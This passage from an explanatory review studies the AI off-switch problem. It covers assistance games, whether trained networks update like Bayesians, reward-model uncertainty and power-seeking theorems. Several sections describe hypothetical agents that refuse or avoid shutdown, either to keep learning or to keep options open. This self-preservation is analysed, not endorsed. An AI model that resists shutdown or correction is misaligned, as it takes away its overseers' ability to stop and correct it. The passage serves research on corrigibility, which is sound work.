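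According to the objection, an agent that is uncertain about people's goals can do better than accepting shutdown by refusing, learning what it still needs to know, and then acting. In the post's example, an AI system has narrowed down what people want to two incompatible products when they try to switch it off. Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so that picking one at random is worth 0.5 on average. If people would achieve 0.8 by themselves, accepting shutdown is better than guessing. But if the system could stay on and find out which product is right, it would expect to achieve 1.

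The incentive to wait also fades as an agent learns. In the earlier file example with an error-free user, suppose further evidence leaves the mean saving at 1 hour but reduces the standard deviation from 1 hour to 0.25. Δ falls from about five minutes to less than a hundredth of a second, so even a delay of a hundredth of a second makes the agent act without asking. An overconfident approximation could produce the same narrow belief and the same behaviour without the evidence. If the evidence is sound, the chance of harm is about 1 in 30,000, and the user loses almost nothing when the agent stops asking.

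Russell replies that staying on to observe is an action, so the off-switch argument applies to it too. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody has a reason to object. If it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, the agent should be unsure whether people would allow it, and so should let them decide.

Even with exact updating, whether an agent accepts shutdown depends on what it can infer from the order. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, describe a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, worth −1 and +1 each time, although the robot does not know these values. In the first round it proposes the bad action, and the human orders it to shut down. If there were only one round, the robot would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose the other action, because it has learned only that the first action was bad.

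Freedman and Gleave fix the game by also letting the human answer "wait". If she orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that nothing it might do later is worth staying on for, so it has no incentive to refuse.

This repair requires the robot's model to include the owner's real reasons. Russell accepts that the prior must not rule out the truth. How much probability it gives to the truth matters less. The household robot's owner says "stop" for 90% of papers that matter and 10% of papers that don't. Even if the robot's prior probability that the papers matter is 1 in 1,000, four independent "stops" raise it to about 87%. If the prior is zero, no number of "stops" will change it.

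Russell adds that a prior might exclude people's true preferences but include a close substitute. If acting on the substitute gave people 99.9% of what was achievable, they would probably still be much better off than on their own.

Yudkowsky answers that an agent can stop deferring before it is certain. It stops when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, and then acts on the average of its remaining beliefs. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expects that, with any learning rule anyone can currently state, this average would be far from what people value.

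Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether an AI system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. This is possible, since Carey's sign error and the missing feature in the heating example both produce such a model on a small scale. The exchange does not establish how likely it is in a system that learns its model from data.

In a comment on his and Freedman's post, Gleave questions whether people should want an agent that always defers. He would not want an assistant that asked for approval before every minor action, and prefers one that asks only when it is uncertain, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated. Freedman and Gleave also observe that when the agents in their examples disobey a shutdown order, they typically pause or seek more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected.

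## Whether trained neural networks update like Bayesians

The agents in the examples so far were given beliefs about what people want, but a trained neural network must get any such beliefs from its training. When researchers describe neural networks as Bayesian, they usually mean either that training resembles drawing a network at random from a Bayesian posterior, or that a trained network revises its predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires when it reads new text. Either claim could be true without the other. Both could also be true of a network whose only uncertainty is about the next word of a sentence, while the off-switch argument requires uncertainty about what an action is worth to a human.

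### Training as sampling from a posterior

Many networks can fit the same training examples perfectly and still disagree about new ones. A Bayesian would give each of them a posterior probability. Developers instead train one network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random parameters and adjusts them after each small batch of examples. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested whether SGD arrives at each of these networks about as often as its posterior probability implies.

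Mingard and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then recorded its answers on 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ possible patterns of answers. They repeated the training a million times from different starting points and counted how often each pattern appeared. In the Bayesian comparison, a pattern's prior probability is the chance that a network with random parameters produces it. Its posterior probability is the same chance among only the random networks that classify every training image correctly. Random networks would almost never classify all 10,000 correctly, so the researchers estimated the posterior with a method that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

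The two distributions were close. Patterns that appeared under both methods accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A pattern's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average pattern has a posterior probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The average error on the new images was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for the posterior. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had reported similar agreement for artificial true-or-false functions, along with possible signs that SGD sometimes differs from the posterior.

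If reward models behaved like this, the members of an ensemble would be close to independent draws from a posterior over reward functions, the favourable case in the earlier calculation with five networks. The prior would be a by-product of the network's design, and nobody would have chosen it with human preferences in mind.

A later paper, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024), questioned this agreement. Instead of using the infinite-width method, it drew random networks until enough of them fitted the training data, which is feasible only for tiny datasets. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, random networks that fitted all 16 classified about 83% of new images correctly, while SGD reached 96.3%. An earlier study had found no such gap, but Peleg and Hein traced this to its choice of starting parameters, which made SGD stall early. Widening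 the network improved SGD's results but barely changed those of the random networks, which should not happen if SGD merely samples from the networks that fit.

The amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose parameters can take only two values, and used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the possible networks reach each level of accuracy. With 30 training images of the ten digits, the typical perfectly fitting network classified 28.5% of new images correctly, and SGD 55.9%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 81.7%. This trend favours Mingard and colleagues, who used far more data, but it doesn't show that the gap vanishes. Across three network designs and two datasets, SGD was still 7 to 12 percentage points ahead at 600 images, and in three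 of the six combinations its lead was slightly larger than at 300.

Nobody can repeat such an experiment on a language model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates that, for a small language model with 31 million parameters, random parameters have a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained ones. Scherlis and Belrose think it "likely false" that training samples from the exact posterior, because SGD doesn't reach neighbouring networks with the right relative probabilities. They defend the weaker claim that the chance of training ending in a given region of well-fitting networks is proportional to the region's prior probability.

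Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, limited by which regions it can reach. Tempering means raising the probabilities to some power and rescaling them. Raising a bell curve to the fourth power halves its standard deviation, which would make an agent as overconfident as the one that reorganised files without asking.

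Even if training sampled perfectly from the posterior, each run would yield only one draw. Suppose the posterior gives a 30% chance that a hotel booking is bad. Then 30% of training runs would produce a network that scores it as bad and 70% would produce one that scores it as good, and each network could output its score with no uncertainty. The uncertainty would exist only across runs, so a developer who deploys a single network would lose it.

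### Why predicting well favours Bayesian updating

A trained language model can adapt to its input even though its parameters no longer change. When its context (the text it has received so far) includes a few examples of a new task, it often performs the task correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, and there is a simple reason to expect it to resemble Bayesian updating.

Suppose each training sequence records the flips of a different coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The network reads the flips so far and outputs a probability of heads for the next one. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual result. Among sequences that start with three heads, four in five continue with a fourth. On the fourth flip of these sequences, a network that outputs 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50, while one that outputs 0.99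 has an average loss of 0.93, because it gives tails a probability of only 0.01 and tails comes up one time in five. The output with the lowest average loss is 0.8, which is also the Bayesian prediction. Training doesn't require showing the network a coin's bias or writing down a prior.

The same holds for any collection of tasks. Let p(y|D) be the Bayesian probability of the next item y after data D, and q(y|D) the network's probability. The network's average loss is then

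loss(q) = loss(p) + E[KL(p(·|D) ‖ q(·|D))]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only if they are identical. Reducing prediction error therefore brings q closer to p. This is why the network described earlier could learn to output posteriors from simulated cases.

The formula also implies that the pull is weak in rare contexts, because the mismatch is an average over the contexts in the training data. A context that occurs once in a million cases, such as an objection to an apparently excellent plan, hardly affects that average. The prior is whatever mix of tasks the training data contains, so if nearly all the training coins had been fair, the best prediction after three heads would have been close to 0.5.

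The network is also learning to predict its data, which may come from a poor reasoner. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) used the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 as a teacher in two games, one about a hidden circuit and the other about a person's taste in films. The teacher picked the most informative question 30% of the time in the circuit game and 0.2% of the time in the film game, where it often opened with the same pair of films. Smaller models trained on its transcripts had the lowest prediction losses of all the students because this teacher was the most predictable, not because it was the best.

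### Testing for drift

An agent that does exact Bayesian updating can't expect its estimate to move in any particular direction, and researchers can test for this property from outside. In the hotel example, the assistant's estimate averaged over the traveller's possible answers was still 10. Similarly, after three heads in three coin flips, the predicted chance of heads is 4/5. It rises to 5/6 if the next flip is heads and falls to 4/6 if it is tails, so the expected prediction is still 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5. A sequence of estimates with this property is called a martingale.

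One way to test whether a language model updates like a Bayesian is to show it a series of coin flips, let it generate more, and add those to its context. The generated flips carry no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian model's predictions should stay the same on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on models such as Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models read 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, then generated 25 or 100 more. Falck and colleagues compared how far the models' predictions drifted with the range that an exact Bayesian model would produce by chance.

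Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models left it more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly. In a third experiment, which described in words whether patients had a symptom and a disease, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drifted. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

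Falck and colleagues also measured how the models' uncertainty shrank as the number of observed flips grew. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 it shrank more slowly than it should have, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. They suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have drifted more than GPT-3 on coin flips because of instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. If so, instruction tuning may also make a model's updating worse.

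These results rule out exact updating in the tested models, which are now several generations old. They are weaker evidence against approximate updating because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate over a long sequence. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. In the off-switch game the agent receives a single answer, so the short sequences are the closer comparison.

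Drift matters for the off switch because Skyrms's condition for trusting one's future beliefs implies the martingale property. An agent whose estimates drift predictably violates that property and so fails the condition. If it knew this about itself, it could have the reason Neth describes for avoiding information. *Position* (2025), a paper on networks that learn Bayesian prediction from simulated tasks, found a mild violation of the property. When the networks were given their own samples as input, their predictions narrowed slightly over the first few steps and then stabilized.

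A common alternative test is whether a model's predictions depend on the order of the evidence, which they should not under exact updating. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that a model can pass this test without having the martingale property. Suppose a network predicts heads with probability 0.9 if most flips so far were heads, 0.1 if most were tails, and 0.5 if they are level. It passes the test because its predictions don't depend on the order of the flips. After one head it predicts 0.9, but its average prediction after the next flip is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, and the martingale property requires this average to be 0.9.

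More recent tests use propositions in ordinary language. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how closely models followed Bayes' theorem when they updated the probabilities of propositions on evidence in the context. Across five model families, larger and more capable models were more consistent with the theorem. All of them had only been pretrained on text prediction, so the result doesn't show whether instruction tuning undoes the gain. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's successive answers to one question satisfy the martingale property. This is the more natural test for an agent that reconsiders a decision several times before it acts.

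### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

Developers can also train for Bayesian updating directly. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined language models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. The task resembles an assistance game, since the model has to infer what a user wants from her choices. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then sees which one the user prefers. The user weighs these features in a fixed way that the model doesn't know.

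A separate program solves this task exactly. It starts with a prior over the possible weights, updates it by Bayes' rule, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model, to reproduce this program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another copy on the flights that users actually preferred.

The copy trained to imitate the Bayesian program agreed with it in 84% of cases, and the copy trained on correct answers agreed with it in 69%. The untrained original was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Imitation probably worked better, even though the Bayesian program is sometimes wrong, because the user's choices in the early rounds depend on preferences that nobody could infer yet. This makes the correct answers partly noise as a training signal, whereas the Bayesian recommendations depend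 only on evidence the model has seen. With unlimited data, training on correct answers should also lead to Bayesian predictions, by the argument about prediction error above.

When the Bayesian-trained copy failed to match the program's choice, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%. It also tended to be uncertain in the same cases as the program, with a correlation of 0.61, against 0.30 for the other copy. But both copies put more probability on their preferred flight than the program did.

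Matching behaviour could still come from a shortcut, so Tsvilodub and colleagues looked inside the networks. They fitted linear probes, simple formulas that estimate the program's current beliefs from a network's internal activity. From the middle layers on, the probes recovered these beliefs well from the Bayesian-trained copy, less well from the other, and hardly at all from the original. They then overwrote part of the activity with the pattern typical of a particular kind of user, such as one who strongly prefers low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when the program's would. The Bayesian-trained copy scored 77% on this test, where chance is about 50%. The other copy scored 52%, so its recommendations hardly depended on the beliefs the probes found.

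To separate errors in the beliefs from errors in using them, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the beliefs they had decoded from each copy and calculated the best recommendation by formula. This raised agreement with the program by only two points, to 86%, for the Bayesian-trained copy, and by nine points, to 78%, for the copy trained on correct answers. The copy trained on correct answers therefore has two of the faults described earlier, a poorer posterior and a poor choice given that posterior. The Bayesian-trained copy's remaining error is mostly in its beliefs.

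This is the best evidence so far that a language model can hold something like a posterior over a person's preferences and act on it, but the setting was narrow. The designers supplied the four features and the possible weights, so the true preferences were always among the hypotheses, and the users chose without error during training. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced three of a user's choices with random ones, both trained copies agreed with the program less often.

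### What a single reward model leaves out

Most assistants do not learn about human preferences this way. They learn them through a reward model, which developers usually fit to comparisons by assuming that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores that the model gives to the two responses. The result is one number per response, and as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes, such a model provides no measure of uncertainty.

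A network trained to maximise the expected score needs only the average value, because it has nobody to ask during training, as in the first hotel example. Once somebody can answer, the average is no longer enough to decide whether to ask, which also depends on how uncertain the value is. A reward model would score the booking at 10 whether its value was certain to be 10 or could be anywhere from −40 to 60.

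Some information is lost before the model is fitted. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out that the usual method records a preference an annotator holds with 51% confidence the same way as one held with 99% confidence. The paper recommends keeping the stated confidence and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

Learning a reward model from comparisons creates another problem for the off switch. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences. But U is the value of an action relative to having the agent off. Unless people have also compared actions with shutting down or doing nothing, the reward model's scores can't be used to tell whether U is positive.

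### What ensembles and Bayesian reward models restore

Training several reward models reveals some of the uncertainty that a single model doesn't show. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten on the same preference data, starting from the same two-billion-parameter language model. Their scores for the same response varied substantially, and a further check showed that they didn't differ only by constants, which would cancel when two responses are compared.

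A Bayesian last layer requires less computation. A reward model first turns a response into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them. The Bayesian version keeps the features fixed and gives the weights a bell-curve posterior. Each response then has a mean score and a standard deviation, which are the μ and σ in the formula for Δ. Calculating them takes a single pass through the network and a little extra arithmetic.

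Suppose there are two features, and the prior standard deviation of each weight is 1. The model is trained on 99 scores for responses with features (1, 0), and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the first weight falls to 0.1, while that of the second stays at 1. A new response with features (0, 1) then gets a σ of 1, as it should. But the earlier layers might map an unfamiliar response to (1, 0) because they learned to ignore whatever makes it unusual. That response gets a σ of 0.1, so the agent calculates almost no benefit from asking about it.

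A measure of uncertainty is well calibrated if it matches how often and how badly the model is wrong. The variation among ten reward models may not be well calibrated, since all ten could make the same mistake. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) offers an explicit guarantee. Its reward model predicts a range for the reward of each response, then adjusts the width of these ranges on a separate set of calibration examples. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, it widens the ranges until they cover the rewards of at least 90 examples. The reward of a new response then has at least a 90% chance of falling within its range, provided the response is exchangeable with the calibration examples, as it would be if it were drawn at random from the same pool.

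Unfamiliar actions break this assumption, and average coverage can hide the problem. If nine in ten calibration examples are familiar and have 95% coverage, while the rest are unfamiliar and have 45%, overall coverage is 90%. An agent that searches for high-scoring actions may propose unfamiliar ones half the time. The coverage of its proposals then falls to 70%, and its ranges are least reliable for the unfamiliar actions, where a human's answer would be most useful.

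Reward uncertainty can also come from disagreement among people. Suppose half of all users would value an action at 20 and the other half at −10. With enough pooled data, every member of an ensemble would score it at about 5, and the ensemble would appear certain. For a new user, asking is worth 10 and acting at once is worth 5, so the exact Δ is 5. Some of the methods that *RewardUQ* lists predict a variance for the judgements themselves, which would reflect this disagreement. But that variance also includes raters' mistakes, which give an agent no reason to ask.

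Developers mostly use these measures to adjust rewards or training, rather than to decide when an agent should ask the user. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* lowers the reward of uncertain responses, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives them less influence on training. In the file example, the mean and standard deviation are both 1 hour, so an agent that subtracted one and a half standard deviations would value the reorganisation at −0.5 hours and leave the files alone. This avoids the harm but gives up an average benefit of 1 hour, whereas asking the user would be worth 1.083 hours.

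### Which premises gain support

The strict form of Theorem 1 requires the agent to give some probability to its action being harmful. A single reward model does not supply that probability, but an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer can. The results of Mingard and colleagues give some reason to treat an ensemble's spread as a rough posterior. The probability must also be about right for people to benefit as much as the agent expects, and this premise has the least support for unfamiliar actions, where the guarantees no longer hold.

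The work on in-context learning is evidence about how the agent responds to an answer. It counts against Good's theorem's premise that the agent is certain to update exactly. It is compatible with the weaker condition that failures are rare compared with V/L, but a drift in coin flips can't show whether that condition holds, because V and L depend on the decision.

The flight experiments support the off-switch game's assumption that a system's choices can follow from its beliefs about a person's preferences. They also show that this depends on the training signal, since the copy that learned from correct answers encoded beliefs that it barely used. The experiments did not test whether such a system would wait, because the models had to recommend a flight in every round and could not ask the user a question or leave the choice to her.

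## Whether training produces the behaviour the theory calls optimal

The flight models had no way to wait, but even a network that can wait, and would do better by waiting, may not do so. Theorem 1 concerns incentives, meaning which option in a decision has the best expected result. A system's disposition is what it does when the decision arises. An ideal reasoner's disposition always matches its incentive, because by definition it picks the option with the highest expected value, but a trained network's disposition depends on what its training produced and may not match.

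Training can push a network towards the behaviour the theory calls optimal only through the situations it includes. If nobody tries to stop the network during training, or if waiting and acting earn the same reward, nothing pushes it towards waiting. Its response when a person first tries to switch it off will then depend on what it learned in other situations.

### How many shutdowns training needs

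Suppose developers train the file agent by trial and error, with a reward equal to the hours it saves the user. With an error-free user and a mean and standard deviation of 1 hour, waiting gained 0.083 hours over acting at once. Suppose also that the reward on each occasion varies with a standard deviation of 1. The average reward over n occasions then has a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of 1/√n. The gain from waiting equals one standard error when

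n = (1 / 0.0833)² ≈ 144

If an opportunity to wait for the user's decision comes up in one training episode out of a thousand, the agent needs about 144,000 episodes to get 144 of them. Even then, chance would hide the gain about 16% of the time. The calculation also assumes the agent already knows the value of acting at once. If it has to learn both values from experience, it needs 288 occasions with each choice.

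The number of occasions grows with the square of the noise and shrinks with the square of the gain. The other versions of the file example therefore need more:

| Version of the file example | Gain from waiting (hours) | Occasions needed | Episodes, at one occasion per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free user | 0.083 | 144 | 144,000 |
| Error-free user, asking takes 0.02 hours | 0.063 | 250 | 250,000 |
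| User who makes mistakes (β = 0.25) | 0.059 | 290 | 290,000 |
| Error-free user, expected saving of three hours | 0.0004 | over 6 million | over 6 billion |

According to Theorem 1, even an agent that is nearly sure its action is good should wait. This is the part of the result that an agent is least likely to learn through trial and error.

These figures are only a rough guide. A network might need fewer occasions if it can carry over what it learned from similar situations, such as asking for clarification. Developers can also strengthen the signal. If they stage a decision in one episode out of ten, 144 occasions take 1,440 episodes. If they add a bonus worth half an hour for waiting, three occasions are enough, but the agent then waits because of the bonus rather than because the human's answer is useful.

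### AssistanceZero

Noise of this kind caused a standard training method to fail in a much larger assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets its game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. An assistant helps a person build a house, but only the person can see the plan. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each incorrect one. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

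Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that learns directly from rewards. A simulated person completed about 71% of the house alone and about 72% with the PPO assistant, which on balance built none of it. They attributed this to noise in the reward, which depends partly on what the person does, so an assistant that doesn't know the plan will sometimes lose points for a sensible guess. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Such an assistant would never resist a shutdown either, but for reasons unrelated to Theorem 1.

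PPO did slightly better, building about 7% of the house, when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for placing the right blocks. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can take those actions itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. A chess program can calculate the result of any move from the rules. The Minecraft assistant cannot, because it doesn't know what the person will do next or what the house should look like. The network therefore has four outputs:

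- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
- how much reward is still to come
- how likely the person is to take each possible action next
- how likely each location is to hold each type of block in the finished house

Training scores the last two outputs in the same way as the coin-flip predictions, which favours answers close to the exact posterior.

To choose an action, the algorithm simulates many futures. In each one it picks a promising action for the assistant, draws the person's action from the predicted probabilities, and averages the reward over the predicted houses. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, where the network estimates the remaining reward. After these simulations, it favours the actions it tried most often. If the network gives a 60% chance that an empty location should hold stone, placing stone there has an immediate value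 of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At 40% the value is −0.2, so the assistant does better to leave the location empty and see what the person does.

With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house. The share of the house completed rose to about 80%, and the number of blocks the person had to place or break fell from 200 to 158. When the search was switched off after training, the network picked actions directly, without simulating their results, and still built 27% of the house, so it had learned to act as planning would have led it to act.

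Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

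The game doesn't test shutdown, since the person has no off switch, and either player can undo a mistake by breaking a block. The closest evidence is the assistant's response to corrections, because it treats a broken block as information about what the person wants. But the person makes these corrections after the assistant has acted, so the assistant never has to choose between acting immediately and letting her decide.

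If developers added an off switch, the assistant's behaviour would depend on the simulated person it trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues based theirs on 18 recorded sessions with five people. If that simulated person never used the switch, the network would learn to assign a near-zero probability to the switch being used, and the search would hardly ever consider that possibility.

### What an efficient learner can guarantee

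Laidlaw and colleagues measured how well their assistant performed, but did not prove a guarantee of how close it came to the best possible play. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove such a guarantee for a simpler game with many rounds. In each round, the human learns what she wants for that round and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not what she wants, and responds. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

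They compare the players with the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight. One strategy turns the human's wishes into actions, and the other turns her actions into responses. For a chosen share α of that benchmark, the regret is

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward received)

Their algorithms run efficiently, and the regret for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. In the long run, the players therefore average at least about 63% of the best attainable reward. The bound on the regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average regret per round falls to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds without the code and after 100 rounds with it.

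A simple case shows where the 63% comes from. Suppose the human has k buttons and the assistant must assign a response to each. Each response satisfies some of her possible wishes, and she presses whichever button satisfies her current one. The assistant should choose the k responses that together satisfy the most wishes, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Instead, it can repeatedly add the response that satisfies the most wishes still unmet. Each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best total, so at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left after k picks. This limit is 25% for two buttons and rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of buttons grows, so the assistant always reaches at least about 63% of the best total. The paper's algorithms use a more elaborate method with the same limit.

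Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger share in every version of the button problem is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how to turn every such problem into an assistance game. So no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than this share in all assistance games unless RP = NP, which most experts doubt. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never answers yes wrongly and usually answers yes when that is correct. As with the earlier hardness results, particular games may still be easier.

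An assistant can meet this guarantee while ignoring every request to shut down. Suppose the human asks it to stop in one round out of a thousand. It earns 0 when it ignores her and 1 in every other round, for a total of 999 out of a possible 1,000. The guarantee requires only about 632, so the assistant could still meet it if she asked it to stop in a third of all rounds and it ignored her every time.

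The paper's algorithm may do better than the guarantee requires. Its assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action, so one learner would deal only with requests to stop. If stopping consistently earned more reward, that learner would tend to learn this. But it learns only when the human makes such a request, so rare requests slow its learning, as they do the file agent's.

Bounded rewards also cannot represent catastrophes, because the loss from ignoring a request can never exceed the gain from one ordinary round. Rescaling larger losses to fit the bounds doesn't help. Suppose ordinary rounds are worth between 0 and 1, and a catastrophe is worth −999,999. Adding 999,999 to every reward and dividing by a million puts catastrophes at 0 and ordinary rounds at 0.999999 or above. An assistant that caused a catastrophe in a third of all rounds would still receive about 67% of the best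 attainable rescaled reward, which is enough to meet the guarantee.

Two further assumptions matter for shutdown. The human has to follow a learning algorithm of her own, and her wishes can change from round to round but cannot depend on what happened earlier. The second assumption excludes someone who wants to switch an assistant off because of what it has just done. If an opponent can choose the human's wishes in response to earlier play, the players can fall short of the best fixed pair by a constant amount per round, however they learn. In some games with nine human actions, this shortfall is at least 0.4 per round.

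### Avoiding shutdown without being optimal

Training may fail to teach an agent to wait, and some researchers argue that it will tend to produce agents that avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proved that, in many environments where an agent can be shut down, the best strategy for most reward functions is to stay on and keep options open. It left the behaviour of trained agents to future work.

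Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that the agent does not have to be optimal. In their simplest example, from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he ends up with a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so he goes left. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes him go right, and so does swapping those of death and the apple. If the three values are all different, he survives under four of their six possible arrangements.

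The argument needs only a decision procedure whose choices can be redirected by changing its settings, which Turner and Tadepalli call retargetable. If each setting that leads to death can be rearranged into n settings that lead to survival, and no two death settings share any of these, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. One of their example procedures takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses death only if the number is 1. It has no preferences, but it chooses survival under the other five settings.

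Developers retarget a trained agent by changing its rewards. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can retarget it. An algorithm that explores more widely can learn to fetch either a key from the first room or a sword from another, whichever is rewarded more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. If so, advanced training would produce agents that seek power under most reward functions.

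Developers do not choose rewards at random, however, and training shapes an agent's goals to fit those rewards. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Its example is the game CoinRun. If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end behave identically. When researchers moved the coin, a trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

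Suppose the trained agent reaches an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Its behaviour in training gives no information about how it values the states ahead, so every rearrangement of those values fits the training equally well. For example, let shutdown be worth 12 once and another state be worth 1 for every step the agent spends there. If the agent discounts each further step by 10%, staying in that state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so it shuts down. If the two values are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and staying is worth 120, so it carries on. If there are n states that the agent can keep returning to, at least n goals avoid shutdown for every one that accepts it. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals avoid it.

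This result is compatible with Theorem 1 because the two concern different kinds of agent. Krakovna and Kramar's agent has a fixed goal and learns nothing from shutdown, which is like the lightning strike in the hotel example. Which result applies to a trained system depends on the goals, if any, that training gives it.

### Objections to counting goals

Krakovna and Kramar make the simplifying assumption that training picks at random among the goals that fit the training data. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest that training instead strongly favours some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose nine goals avoid shutdown and one accepts it, but training is 20 times as likely to produce the accepting goal as any one of the others. The agent then accepts shutdown with probability 20/29, or 69%. A bias towards the other goals would make avoidance even more likely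 than the 90% expected if all ten goals were equally likely.

They also assume that no state has a negative value. Suppose shutdown is worth −1 and staying on is worth −2 at each of ten steps, or −20 in total, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the values makes shutdown worth −2 and staying on worth −10 in total, so the agent still shuts down and the counting argument fails. Negative values are central to the off-switch game, where the human switches the agent off because its action would do harm.

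Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such theorems assume very little about the people who design the agent. The theorems show at most that designers must use some judgement, but the question is what will happen when they do. He also argues that a threat matters less if designers can easily fix it. In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, developers could try including shutdown in training. The agent's behaviour would then limit how much it could value shutdown relative to other states, so some of the rearrangements used in the proof would no longer be possible. The proof that the agent avoids shutdown would fail, but this would not prove that the agent accepts shutdown in unfamiliar situations.

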